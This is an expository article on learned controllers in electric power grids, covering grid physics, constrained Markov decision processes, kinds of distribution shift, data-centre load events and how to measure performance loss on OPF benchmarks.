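# Learned Controllers in Power Grids: Distribution Shift, Cooperative Control and Stress Testing for Rare Events

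## How a power grid is run and where learned controllers come in

A learned controller is a decision rule, called a policy, that proposes or takes actions on an electric power grid, such as rerouting power, changing generator output or keeping voltages within range. Grids are already heavily automated, and engineers designed most of that automation from physical models. A learned controller instead gets its policy from a training procedure that uses past records or a simulator. This can make it quick at problems too large to solve from scratch every few minutes, but it also makes the controller dependent on the conditions it was trained under.

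### Balance, voltage and line limits

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. Frequency shows whether it does. The nominal value is 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, and it follows the speed at which the large generators rotate. When consumption exceeds generation, the machines give up some of their energy of motion and slow down. To a first approximation,

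$$\frac{df}{dt}=\frac{f_0}{2H}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{gen}}-P_{\text{load}}}{S}$$

where $f_0$ is the nominal frequency, $S$ the combined rating of the machines, and $H$ the number of seconds for which their stored rotational energy could supply that rating. Take $H=5$ seconds and a sudden loss of generation worth 2% of $S$: a 50 Hz grid begins to fall by 0.1 Hz every second. Wind farms, solar plants and batteries connect through power electronics and usually add no rotating mass, so as they replace older plant $H$ shrinks and the same loss leaves less time to respond.

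Voltage is more local and depends heavily on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that swings back and forth between sources and equipment without delivering net energy. Operators hold voltage near its nominal value with generator settings, transformers and capacitor banks. Lines can also carry only limited current, because current heats them and makes them sag, and a line that sags into a tree will short-circuit and trip.

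Nobody can send power down a chosen line. It spreads over every available path according to the electrical properties of the network, so operators steer it indirectly, by changing who generates how much or by changing the topology, meaning which lines and substation elements connect to which. To find out what a given setting of generation, load and topology (an operating point) will do, they run an AC power flow. For each node, or bus, $i$ of the network the calculation has to satisfy

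$$P_i=V_i\sum_k V_k\,(G_{ik}\cos\theta_{ik}+B_{ik}\sin\theta_{ik}),\qquad Q_i=V_i\sum_k V_k\,(G_{ik}\sin\theta_{ik}-B_{ik}\cos\theta_{ik})$$

Here $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the active and reactive power entering the network at the bus, $V$ is voltage magnitude, $\theta_{ik}$ is the difference in voltage angle between buses $i$ and $k$, and $G$ and $B$ are constants of the lines. The equations are nonlinear, and software solves them iteratively. The DC version assumes that every voltage magnitude is at its nominal value, that angle differences are small and that lines have no losses. These assumptions make the equations linear, and the flow from $i$ to $k$ becomes $(\theta_i-\theta_k)/x_{ik}$, where $x_{ik}$ is the reactance of the line. The DC version is fast to solve and often accurate enough for active power, but because it fixes voltage magnitudes, DC tests cannot show how a controller affects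 them.

Optimal power flow (OPF) finds the generator outputs with the lowest total cost that satisfy the power flow equations, the limits of each generator, the voltage range at each bus and the limit of each line. Even with the cheapest solution, the loss of one line may overload another. Suppose two parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 60 MW each. If one trips, the other must carry about 120 MW, which is over its limit. The loss of a line, generator or other element is called a contingency, and N-1 security requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single credible element. The two lines in this example don't meet that requirement. An operator could fix this by redispatch, lowering generation by 20 MW on the sending side and raising it by 20 MW on the receiving side. This would reduce the total flow to 100 MW, which one line can carry.

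Security-constrained OPF builds contingency checks into the optimisation, so the problem grows with every contingency on the list. ERCOT, which manages 90% of the electric load in Texas, has to limit the scope of its real-time studies because the calculation takes so much time, according to its review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Much of the interest in learned methods comes from this bottleneck.

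### Decisions from milliseconds to hours

| Time available | Typical decision | Who or what usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Disconnect a faulted line or machine | Protection relays with preset rules |
| Seconds | Arrest a change in frequency; hold a generator's voltage | Local regulators on generators, then a central frequency controller |
| Minutes | Redispatch generators, call up reserves, switch substation connections | Operators, with market and security software |
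| Hours to a day | Start and stop large plants, schedule outages, plan for congested lines | Planners, with optimisation software |

Automatic control is thus already well established in the upper half of the table. According to MathWorks' *Energy Speaker Series*, every control area in Continental Europe has a load-frequency controller that activates secondary reserves automatically.

Even advocates of learned controllers are cautious about how far up the table to use them. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) rule out relay protection because training cannot cover every fault and the response may come too late. They have similar doubts about emergency control, where the whole loop has perhaps 100 to 300 milliseconds. They also advise against core dispatch with strict safety requirements, where OPF gives firmer assurance,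 but they list generator control as a suitable use. Their judgments seem to depend more on how much harm a broken limit would do than on the kind of decision.

### Forecasters, surrogates and controllers

The power industry uses "AI" for at least three kinds of learned system, and evidence about one transfers poorly to the others. A forecaster predicts something the operator does not control, such as tomorrow's demand. This is the oldest use, and researchers were trying neural networks on load forecasting by 1990 (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*). A surrogate quickly approximates a full grid calculation. Given an operating point, it might estimate the line flows that an AC power flow would compute or the dispatch that OPF would choose. A controller maps the state of the grid to an action.

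Forecasts, surrogates and controllers differ in what happens after an error. A bad forecast still has to pass through dispatch software and an operator before it affects the grid. A surrogate can report a flow of 95 MW on a line that would really carry 105 MW, and anyone relying on it gets no warning of the higher flow. A controller's error changes the grid directly, so the next state the controller receives is partly a result of its own action. A single product may well combine all three, for example a controller that uses a forecast and tests its options on a surrogate.

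### A grid action as a Markov decision process

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to improve a policy by trial and error, nearly always in simulation. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a reward $R$ for each step, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state either an action or a probability for each action.

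In the 20 MW redispatch on the two-line corridor, the state consists of the flows, the voltages, the generator outputs and the list of lines in service. The action is either to shift the 20 MW or to do nothing. The next state, five minutes later, depends on the action, the weather, demand and any line trips. The reward is the negative of the redispatch cost, so doing nothing gives the highest reward.

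Something has to pull the other way. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second quantity, a constraint cost $C$, and asks for

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

Let $C$ be 1 in any five-minute step in which a line exceeds its limit and 0 otherwise. Sum $C$ over one day without discounting, and set $\varepsilon$ to 1, so that the constraint allows an average of one overloaded step a day. Suppose that a policy never redispatches, and that on one day in a hundred one of the two lines trips and the other then runs at 120 MW for 50 steps, a little over four hours. The average is 0.5 overloaded steps a day, so the policy satisfies the constraint, and it collects more reward than a careful policy would. But it leaves the corridor insecure every day of the year,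 and in a real grid the second line would probably trip long before the four hours were up.

A limit on expected cost therefore applies to an average over many days, so a single action can break a physical limit without violating the constraint. The average also depends on the conditions. If the line trips one day in twenty during a stormy season, the same policy causes an average of 2.5 overloaded steps a day and violates the constraint. Such a difference between training conditions and operating conditions is called distribution shift.

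An instantaneous constraint must hold at every step. Su and colleagues note that most grid limits are of this type, though rules sometimes allow voltage or line current to exceed its limit briefly. Limits on the controller's actions are easy to enforce by removing the forbidden settings. Guaranteeing that the next state will be safe is harder, they explain, because the grid's response is nonlinear. Some common training methods, such as Lagrangian relaxation, penalize violations and so can only discourage them. Others correct each action before it takes effect, but they rely on a model of the grid. Su and colleagues warn that if the model is inaccurate, a constraint satisfied in theory may be violated on the real system.

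Almost all the experiments run on standard networks. The IEEE test systems are public data sets with fixed numbers of buses (commonly 14, 30, 57, 118 or 300), and several describe parts of the American Midwest's grid in the early 1960s. They make results comparable, but they contain no wind farms or battery fleets unless a researcher adds them. Grid2Op is an open-source simulator from RTE, the French transmission operator, and the basis of the *Learning to Run a Power Network* competitions. At each step, typically every five minutes, a controller can switch substation connections or redispatch generators as load and renewable output change. A line that stays overloaded for a few steps disconnects, and a collapse ends the run. Grid2Op computes a power flow at each step but does not simulate the milliseconds in between, so survival in Grid2Op is little evidence of frequency stability or of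 how protection would behave.

### What learned systems do in control rooms now

Forecasting is the established use of learned models in grid operation. By August 2025 ERCOT had learned tools that predict the state of charge of the batteries on its system and the demand of large flexible loads, from two hours ahead in five-minute steps to a week ahead in hourly steps. The main forecast averages several models, and a separate neural network covers some extreme weather, which suggests that ERCOT did not expect one model to work in both ordinary and extreme weather. A learned tool to catch errors in market prices was still in development, and ERCOT listed faster security-constrained OPF through learning only as a potential use. Conventional calculations are also getting faster. *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (IT Brief UK, April 2026) reports that the Dutch operator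 has deployed a new grid-analysis platform that runs its standard security processes at least ten times faster. A learned surrogate has to beat that baseline, and older comparisons may overstate its advantage.

Other systems advise operators. In TenneT's control room, a tool called GridOptions recommends topology changes up to a day ahead to relieve congested lines. Its developers claim in *GridOptions Tool* that its strategies improve significantly on those that operators already knew. The tool searches for a varied set of good options, and the operator chooses among them. It is not strictly a learned controller, because it runs a new optimisation each time instead of applying a trained policy. Such tools are spreading. NESO, the system operator for Great Britain, counts 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States with topology optimisation partly developed and in operation,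 but still describes the technology as early.

The language-model assistants of 2026 are even further from controlling the grid directly. The Electric Power Research Institute's assistant sorts alarms and answers plain-English questions about the network (EPRI, 2026). Germany's electrical engineering association, VDE (2026), reports that an assistant from the Fraunhofer institutes helps staff with their analyses but does not intervene in operations.

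Some controllers also act automatically, and the clearest case is at Swissgrid, the Swiss national transmission operator, which has to buy control energy whenever generation and consumption differ. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, the company first had a decision-support tool that operators hardly used, partly because it took so much time, and a team of interns came into the control centre to increase its use. Between January and May 2025, the company turned the tool into an autopilot. It now predicts how much control energy the grid will need, selects the most economical offers and activates them without waiting for approval, while operators regularly review the results.

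The autopilot is limited evidence about learned control. A learned model is well suited to predicting a need, but ordinary optimisation can pick the cheapest offer, so the label "AI" does not show how much of the decision rule comes from data. The task is also forgiving. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* explains that the system calls the slower, manually activated reserve first and keeps the fast automatic reserve for critical situations, which presumably leaves fast reserve available when it misjudges. Steiner, who works in the company's communications department, gives no figures for errors or savings. Swissgrid (2026) reports that it now activates less control energy and that costs have fallen, but it credits market reforms.

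Reinforcement learning was used in power plants and buildings before it was used on the grid itself. Su and colleagues list a system that tunes four gas turbines, cooling systems in buildings (with energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites) and combustion control in four Chinese coal plants, where experiments lasting an hour or so raised efficiency by at most about half a percentage point. A mistake in any of these systems affects only one site. Verdantix's *Market Insight* reports the same pattern among utilities, with adoption accelerating in forecasting and planning but still limited in real-time autonomous control.

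### Shift, cooperation and stress testing

The US National Science Foundation has funded research on the obstacles to moving from these modest uses to a controller that could act on a transmission grid. In a notice dated October 31, 2023, NSF (2023) announced 10.9 million dollars for the first eleven projects of its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, a partnership with the funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. One of the grants went to Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, for "Safety under Distributional Shift in Learning-Enabled Power Systems". According to NSF's summary, the researchers are to design learning-enabled systems for safety-critical use, explore cooperative decision-making, and apply rigorous stress testing so that the systems keep working during rare or unexpected events. Ming Jin of Virginia Tech leads the work with Javad Lavaei of Berkeley.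 The Sanghani Center's *Ming Jin receives NSF grant to introduce antifragility into power systems* describes the goal as a system that is antifragile, meaning that it gains from shocks instead of only withstanding them as a robust system does.

Distribution shift, cooperative control and stress testing for rare events are hard to separate on a grid. If controllers at the two ends of a transmission corridor both respond to the same heavy flow, each changes the conditions the other was trained on, so poor cooperation causes distribution shift. Losing a line during a storm is also a shift, and it is so rare that it may appear in neither the training data nor an ordinary random test.

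NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains why testing needed separate funding. The usual practice of scoring a model on a fixed test set gives "only limited assurance" once the system encounters unprecedented conditions, and a proof that covers every possible input may be infeasible. NSF therefore asked for evidence from systematically generated data that are realistic yet suitably pessimistic. It also required every applicant to name the environmental assumptions under which the claimed safety holds. For the policy that never redispatches, the assumption would have been that a line trips on no more than one day in fifty.

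## Why a learned controller fails when conditions change

A line's trip rate can differ between training and use, and so can demand, the network, the meters and sometimes the task itself. A controller's own actions can also cause the change. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, note that distribution shift could lower a policy's expected return, meaning the expected sum of rewards. A shift does not always lower it, though. For example, most controllers would probably do better in a mild winter.

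### The kinds of shift

The remedy depends on which probability has changed, so it helps to write that down. Let $x$ be the input a model receives and $y$ the right answer. Let $s$ be the true state of the grid, $a$ an action and $s'$ the next state.

The simplest case is a change in the inputs alone:

$$p_{\text{use}}(x)\neq p_{\text{train}}(x),\qquad p_{\text{use}}(y\mid x)=p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)$$

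Suppose a surrogate has learned OPF solutions for a region where demand peaks at seven in the evening, and residents then buy electric cars that charge after midnight. The power flow equations and the cheapest dispatch for any given load pattern stay the same. But the surrogate must now predict dispatch for load patterns with few similar training examples, where a fitted function's error has no general limit.

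With changed dynamics, the same action in the same state leads somewhere else:

$$P_{\text{use}}(s'\mid s,a)\neq P_{\text{train}}(s'\mid s,a)$$

A learned controller can fail when the grid's topology changes. If the two lines of a corridor have equal reactance, a 20 MW redispatch takes 10 MW off each. With one line out of service, it takes all 20 MW off the other, so a controller that learned to expect 10 MW is wrong by a factor of two. A controller can also fail when inverters change the grid's dynamics. If they halve the inertia constant $H$, frequency falls twice as fast after the same loss of generation. Large computing loads change the dynamics too, because they can disconnect when voltage dips.

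Sometimes the inputs look familiar and the right answer has changed:

$$p_{\text{use}}(y\mid x)\neq p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)$$

Suppose an inspection finds a damaged joint, and the operator lowers the line's limit from 100 MW to 90 MW. A controller that does not receive line limits as an input will still do nothing when the flow is 95 MW, as it learned to in training. Monitoring the inputs for unusual values would not reveal the problem. Changed dynamics often alter the best action for the same inputs too, because the best action depends on the results of each action. In practice, one event can fit several of these categories.

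Faulty measurements leave the grid alone and change what the controller observes. If $o$ is the observation, then

$$p_{\text{use}}(o\mid s)\neq p_{\text{train}}(o\mid s)$$

If a meter sticks at 92 MW while the line carries 104 MW, even a policy that acts perfectly when given the true state would do the wrong thing. Controllers trained in simulation are especially vulnerable to such errors, because simulators usually supply exact values unless someone adds the noise, delays and stuck meters that occur in real operation.

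### Shift that the controller causes

Load, weather, equipment and meters can all stay the same and the controller can still meet unfamiliar conditions. Let

$$d^{\pi}(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\Pr(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, and let $\pi_0$ be the rule that the earlier operator followed. Feedback-induced shift means $d^{\pi}\neq d^{\pi_0}$. If the operator kept the flow over a corridor below 100 MW and a cost-minimising controller runs it at 120 MW, the old records contain hardly any hours like the ones the controller now produces. A surrogate fitted to those records is then least reliable in the states the controller visits most.

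Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, measured the effect by comparing two dispatch rules that served the same loads on a heavily loaded version of the IEEE 300-bus system. The first rule represented the historical operator and spread generation proportionally. The second was a DC-OPF that minimised cost and enforced line limits with every line in service, but had no N-1 constraints. When Manoharan removed lines one at a time and ran an AC power flow for each case, 30% of the contingencies overloaded at least one line under the operator's rule, compared with 61% under the economic rule.

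The change of rule also weakened a safety check. Operators rarely have time to run an AC power flow on every contingency, so they use a fast linear estimate to screen for the ones worth a full calculation. Manoharan set the screen's threshold on the operator's data to allow up to 15% of the skipped contingencies to cause overloads. Under the economic rule, the figure was slightly higher, at 16.6%. The result was far worse on the 1,354-bus PEGASE system, where the stress came from scaled-up load and 67% of the contingencies skipped under a historical threshold caused overloads. The linear estimate itself had failed, so a stricter threshold would not have solved the problem. In a group of contingencies that all caused overloads, the estimate predicted none for 97% of them.

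The economic rule was not a learned controller, and it did badly partly because it had no N-1 constraints to satisfy. The doubling therefore does not estimate how a learned controller would perform, which Manoharan leaves to future work. But the loads were identical in both runs, so the experiment shows that changing the decision rule is enough to invalidate a violation rate estimated from the old operator's records. More of those records would not help, since they all come from the same distribution, $d^{\pi_0}$.

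A policy trained by trial and error in a simulator is less exposed to shifts caused by its own actions, because it encounters the resulting states during training. The forecasts, surrogate models and screening tools around it usually aren't trained on those states. Other controllers that are still learning can also change the conditions on the grid.

### Cheap dispatch leaves little margin

On a congested grid, OPF loads some line up to its limit. If cheap generation is at one end of a line, every extra megawatt sent over the line saves money until the line is full. A surrogate or controller that imitates OPF well will also load the line to its limit, where a small error is most likely to overload it.

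Take a line with a limit of 100 MW and a dispatch that is meant to load it to 98 MW, which leaves a margin of 2 MW. Let the error be the actual flow minus the predicted flow, and assume that it is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The flow exceeds the limit with probability

$$\Pr(\text{error}>2)=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{2-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

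| Mean error | Standard deviation | Mean absolute error | Cases over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 1 MW | 0.80 MW | 2.3% |
| 1 MW | 1 MW | 1.17 MW | 16% |
| 0 MW | 3 MW | 2.39 MW | 25% |
| 1 MW | 3 MW | 2.53 MW | 37% |

From the top row to the bottom, the mean absolute error roughly triples, but the violation rate rises sixteenfold. A developer who reports only the average error would miss that the line is now over its limit more than a third of the time. Even a small bias, which shifts the mean by 1 MW without changing the spread, multiplies the violation rate by seven.

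Widening the margin to 7 MW brings the chance that the line exceeds its limit back to 2.3% under the errors in the bottom row. The operator then gives up 5 MW of cheap power whenever the line is congested. A congested grid also has more than one such line. If there are ten and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds its limit at the original margin is 21% under the original errors and 99% under the shifted ones. Real flow errors are correlated, so these figures are only illustrations.

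Optimisation can also create a bias where the surrogate had none. Suppose ten dispatch plans would put the same true flow on the line, and the surrogate's errors for them are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 MW. A program that picks the plan with the lowest predicted flow will on average pick one whose flow the surrogate understates by about 1.5 MW, and understating the flow is the dangerous direction. This happens even without distribution shift, and larger errors under shift make it worse.

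### Errors add up over a sequence of actions

A dispatch error at noon affects the state the controller starts from at 12:05. A standard method bounds how much a small change in dynamics can worsen the controller's performance over a long run.

Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and $R$ and depend only on the current state and action. The return can then never exceed $R/(1-\gamma)$. Let $P$ be the transition probabilities in training and $P'$ those in use, and let $e$ be the largest total-variation distance between them for any state and action. A total-variation distance of 0.01 means that no event at the next step differs in probability by more than 0.01 between the two. Write $V(s)$ and $V'(s)$ for the expected return of the same policy, starting in $s$, under $P$ and $P'$. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves

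$$V(s)-V'(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'\mid s,a)-P'(s'\mid s,a)\big]V(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}P'(s'\mid s,a)\big[V(s')-V'(s')\big]$$

At worst, the change in dynamics moves a probability of $e$ from the best possible next state to the worst. The values of those two states differ by at most $R/(1-\gamma)$, so the sum over $P-P'$ is at most $eR/(1-\gamma)$. The remaining sum is an average of gaps between $V$ and $V'$, so it cannot exceed the largest such gap, $\Delta$. Hence

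$$\Delta\le\frac{\gamma eR}{1-\gamma}+\gamma\Delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\Delta\le\frac{\gamma eR}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ and $e=0.01$, the bound is $99R$, and the largest possible return is $100R$. The bound therefore does not rule out losing almost all of the return when the transition probabilities change by one percentage point.

The size of the loss depends on whether the grid recovers. Suppose that the reward in training is $R$ at every step, and that in use each step carries a 1% chance of a collapse, after which the reward is zero. The expected return falls from $100R$ to about $50R$. With five-minute steps, this grid would collapse after a little over eight hours on average, so a shift of 0.01 per step is not small. If the grid has the same 1% chance of a failure but loses only one step's reward and then recovers, the expected return falls by only about $1R$. Both cases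 satisfy the bound, so it is of little use for predicting the loss on a particular grid.

The bound is also a poor fit for power flow calculations, because total variation ignores distance. If a simulator predicts exactly 95.0 MW and the real line carries exactly 95.1 MW, the two distributions do not overlap, so $e$ is 1 and the bound is $9{,}900R$, far more than the controller could ever earn or lose. The bound also concerns expected reward for a fixed policy, so a low value would not rule out broken limits or show how much better a retrained policy could do.

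The derivation explains why long horizons are dangerous. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the number of steps at which the dynamics can go wrong, and the other from how long each mistake can continue to reduce reward. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1% of the maximum return at $\gamma=0.99$, a developer would need to show that $e$ is about 0.0001 or less in every state. Such a small error is hard to believe on a grid, particularly in states the controller reaches only after an earlier mistake, where there are fewer data to learn from.

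### Averages give rare states little weight

Up to a constant factor, the return that training maximises is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\,r(s,\pi(s))$$

where $r$ is the reward for the policy's action in state $s$. Each state counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose severe storms make up one step in 10,000, and a careless action during a storm costs 1,000 units. A cautious policy avoids that loss but costs an extra 0.2 units at every step, because it keeps more generation in reserve. The careless policy loses only 0.1 units per step on average, so it scores higher in training. If storms become ten times as frequent, its average loss rises to 1 unit per step, while the cautious policy still pays 0.2.

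The careless policy made no mistake under its training objective. A designer can change that objective by raising the penalty for storm losses, but storm examples would still be scarce. A year of five-minute records has 105,120 steps, of which about ten would be storm steps. All ten might come from one afternoon, so a policy can fit them perfectly and still have learned very little about the next storm.

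An agent's average return can also hide a decline in its performance. Fujimoto and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which three agents all have an average return of 10 under steadily worsening distribution shift. One agent starts with the highest returns and ends with the lowest, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to the training environment.

### Load forecasts in the lockdowns of 2020

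In the spring of 2020, governments closed offices, schools and much of industry within days. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2020* reported that full lockdowns cut electricity demand by 20% or more in several countries, and that for weeks daily demand followed a pattern like a long Sunday's. If demand falls to 80% of its usual level, an otherwise exact forecast based on the calendar and the weather is 25% too high, compared with ordinary day-ahead errors of a few percent on a large grid.

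Dates and temperatures in April 2020 were well within the range of earlier years, but demand under those conditions had fallen, so checking these inputs would not have revealed the change. Models that also used the previous day's load could catch up within days, though they would go wrong again when businesses reopened. Staff could read the news and correct a forecast by hand. A controller that acted directly on the forecast would have scheduled too much generation just when light loading was pushing voltages up, a condition it might rarely have encountered.

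### Computing loads and NERC's alert

Lockdowns changed how much power people used, but demand stayed passive, whereas data centres react to the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's transmission grids, issued a Level 3 alert about data centres on May 4, 2026, its third at that level. In NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), "computational load" covers artificial intelligence training, cryptocurrency mining and traditional data centres.

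These sites draw power through electronic supplies with backup. When voltage dips, protective equipment may switch a site to its own batteries and generators, removing its load from the grid. According to NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), this has happened many times since 2022 in both the Eastern and the Texas Interconnections, and planning studies had not predicted the losses. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes load reductions and oscillations that occur within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". A controller that acts every five minutes could respond only after they had occurred.

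The largest event so far on the grid of PJM, the operator for Virginia and much of the mid-Atlantic, came on July 22, 2026, eleven weeks after the alert. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, told PJM's operating committee that a fault on one 230 kV line at 07:56 led about 3,800 MW of load to switch to backup power. The line's protection worked properly. The American Public Power Association, citing the local utility Dominion, reports that voltage rose after the first 2,970 MW left the grid, and that the high voltage then caused more load to leave. PJM saw large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant harm to reliability. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reports that in August PJM was considering "ride-through" standards, which would require such sites to stay connected through brief disturbances. Savalia (2026),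 in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, argues that a similar event in 2024, which NERC investigated, shows why such rules will soon be mandatory.

An ordinary N-1 study of the 230 kV line could have passed, because it removes the line, holds demand constant and checks the remaining flows, without modeling the loss of 3,800 MW of demand. If the protection at each site also counts voltage dips and disconnects the load after a set number, two operating points with identical flows and voltages could respond quite differently to the same fault, depending on how many dips came shortly before. A Markov decision process that left this count out of its state would have the wrong dynamics, and no amount of training on it would correct them.

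NERC lists seven actions, several of which are about keeping models up to date as the grid changes. Planners should model computational loads separately from other industrial loads and collect their protection settings. They should also look for credible contingencies in which the combined loss of such loads would violate planning criteria, and add them to their contingency files. A change of use, such as a cryptocurrency mine becoming an AI training site, should prompt a new review. The new site may connect at the same bus and draw the same power, in which case a controller that receives only megawatt readings could not detect the change.

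None of the seven actions is mandatory, and NERC will not penalise companies that ignore them, but binding rules are on their way. NERC planned to put a reliability standard to its board in December 2026, and in November NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to the federal energy regulator, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

As far as the published accounts show, no learned controller played a part in these events. They are relevant because planning models failed to predict the losses, and developers build training simulators from similar models. A simulator that replays demand as a fixed series cannot produce a load that disconnects when voltage dips, however many times a developer runs it. Field data are also scarce. *Large loads continue to reshape power grid planning and operations*, from MRO, a regional reliability body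 in the Midwest, lists limited recording of how large loads behave during disturbances among the gaps NERC found. NERC's alert therefore asks transmission owners to install fault recorders at these sites. Until they do, a developer who wants to train a controller for such an event has to guess much of what the load would do.

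## Measuring how much performance is lost under changed conditions

To test a model for distribution shift, testers freeze it so that it can no longer learn, then score it under conditions that differ from its training in known ways. They freeze the weights of a neural network and also any other values calculated from the training data, such as the averages many models use to rescale their inputs and the alarm thresholds some rely on. If a tester recalculates any of these on the new cases, the model has partly adapted to them, and the test understates the drop in performance.

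### The test procedure

The baseline should come from fresh cases under the training conditions, because a model usually scores better on cases it has already learned from. Let $M(D)$ be the value of a metric, such as prediction error, when the frozen model runs on cases from condition $D$. If $D_0$ is the training condition and $D_1$ the changed one, the degradation ratio is

$$\rho=\frac{M(D_1)}{M(D_0)}$$

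For an error or a violation rate, a ratio of 1 means no loss and a ratio of 10 means a tenfold increase. For survival time, where longer is better, a ratio below 1 means a loss.

The tester changes one factor at a time, preferably in several steps of increasing severity, and then changes factors together. Suppose a controller overloads a line in 1% of cases under training conditions, in 2% with heavier load and in 3% with one line out of service. If the two effects multiplied, heavier load and the outage together would give 6%. The real figure could be 20% if the missing line had been carrying the extra load. The developer needs the combined test to detect this interaction and the single-factor tests to see which factor to work on.

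The tester also needs to record what information each method is given about the change. If a line's limit changes and only one of two methods receives the new value, the difference in their performance partly reflects that extra information.

### Metrics that can disagree

No single metric covers everything an operator cares about, and the usual ones can conflict even without a distribution shift. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 learned methods for DC-OPF and 12 for AC-OPF on the IEEE 30-, 118- and 300-bus systems. The methods range from linear regression to neural networks with a final repair step. Each was trained on 10,000 cases per system and tested on 1,000.

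Prediction error in this benchmark is the average error in generator output as a percentage of average output. It is a poor guide to how far the predictions violate operating limits. When Liu and colleagues gave a plain neural network 35,000 training cases instead of 1,000 on the 118-bus AC problem, its prediction error fell by a factor of six, from 1.29% to 0.22%, but the worst violation of a generator's reactive power limit, averaged over the test cases, fell by less than half.

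Cost is even easier to misread. On the 300-bus DC system, the cost of the linear regression dispatch was within 0.003% of the optimum on average, yet its generator outputs were off by 2.4% and it broke limits. Errors at different generators can cancel out in the total cost. A dispatch that breaks a limit can also be cheaper than the best one that stays within it, so a negative cost gap is usually a sign that the dispatch breaks a limit.

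A report of violations needs at least two numbers, one for their size and one for how often they occur. The benchmark takes the largest violation in each case and averages it over all cases. For line flows, an average of 0.01 could mean that every case has a 1% overload, or that one case in a hundred has a line at twice its rating. A violation rate would distinguish these very different risks.

To score an AC dispatch, the tester runs an AC power flow, but sometimes the solver fails to converge. Such a case has no flows or voltages, so it is left out of every average. On the 300-bus system, a graph neural network, which passes information along the lines of the grid, had a cost gap of 0.062%, compared with 0.701% for the plain network, but only 37.8% of the graph network's cases converged. Another method converged on 33 cases out of 1,000.

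Dropping these cases can make a shift look like an improvement. Suppose that under training conditions 80 cases have an error of 1% and 20 hard cases have an error of 10%, so the average is 2.8%. After a shift, the error on the 80 cases doubles to 2% and the 20 hard cases stop converging. The average over the remaining cases is 2%. A fair report gives the share of cases that converged next to every average. It also either compares methods only on cases that all of them solved or counts each failure as a violation.

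Conventional solvers can benefit in the same way. Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2025), in *PF∆*, published 859,800 solved power flow cases on six grids of 14 to 2,000 buses. They ran Newton-Raphson, the standard iterative method, from a "flat start", in which every voltage begins at its nominal value. It converged on 95.2% of the test cases on the 57-bus grid, 65.7% on the 118-bus grid and 43.4% on the 500-bus grid, and it failed on the 2,000-bus grid, although every case in the data has a solution. The published errors and run times for Newton-Raphson exclude the cases that did not converge, which usually took longer. A flat start is a harsh test, since grid software can often start from the previous solution.

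### Wider and heavier loads on the 118-bus system

For their shift tests, Liu and colleagues froze the models they had trained on the 118-bus system. The first test raised the standard deviation of the random load changes from 12% to 25% and left all limits unchanged. Performance fell moderately, with a median degradation ratio across methods and metrics of about 3 for DC-OPF and 2 for AC-OPF.

The second test used Active Power Increase, a standard heavily loaded version of the same system in which many lines are congested. Nearly every method performed far worse. The table gives the DC results for five methods. The overload column shows the overload on the worst line in each case, averaged over all cases, so 146% means that the load on the worst line averaged about two and a half times its rating.

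| Method (DC-OPF) | Error, training conditions | Error, wider loads | Error, heavy load | Worst line overload, heavy load | Cost gap, heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1.013% | 2.073% | 79.277% | 146% | −28.9% |
| Plain neural network | 0.711% | 1.455% | 78.020% | 146% | −29.2% |
| Network with constraint penalty | 0.364% | 0.791% | 66.399% | 212% | −30.3% |
| Active-set classifier | 0.653% | 17.218% | 77.203% | 495% | −71.9% |
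| Constraint penalty plus projection (QP) | 0.421% | 0.962% | 13.174% | 0% | +3.8% |

The active-set classifier, which predicts which limits will bind and then solves for a dispatch, loads a line to almost six times its rating. Yet it looks best in the last column, with an apparent cost saving of 72%. It also has a better combined violation score on the benchmark, at 5.0 compared with 27.6 for the plain network. That score adds generator violations in units of power to line overloads as fractions of a rating, so the classifier's lack of generator violations outweighs its overloads.

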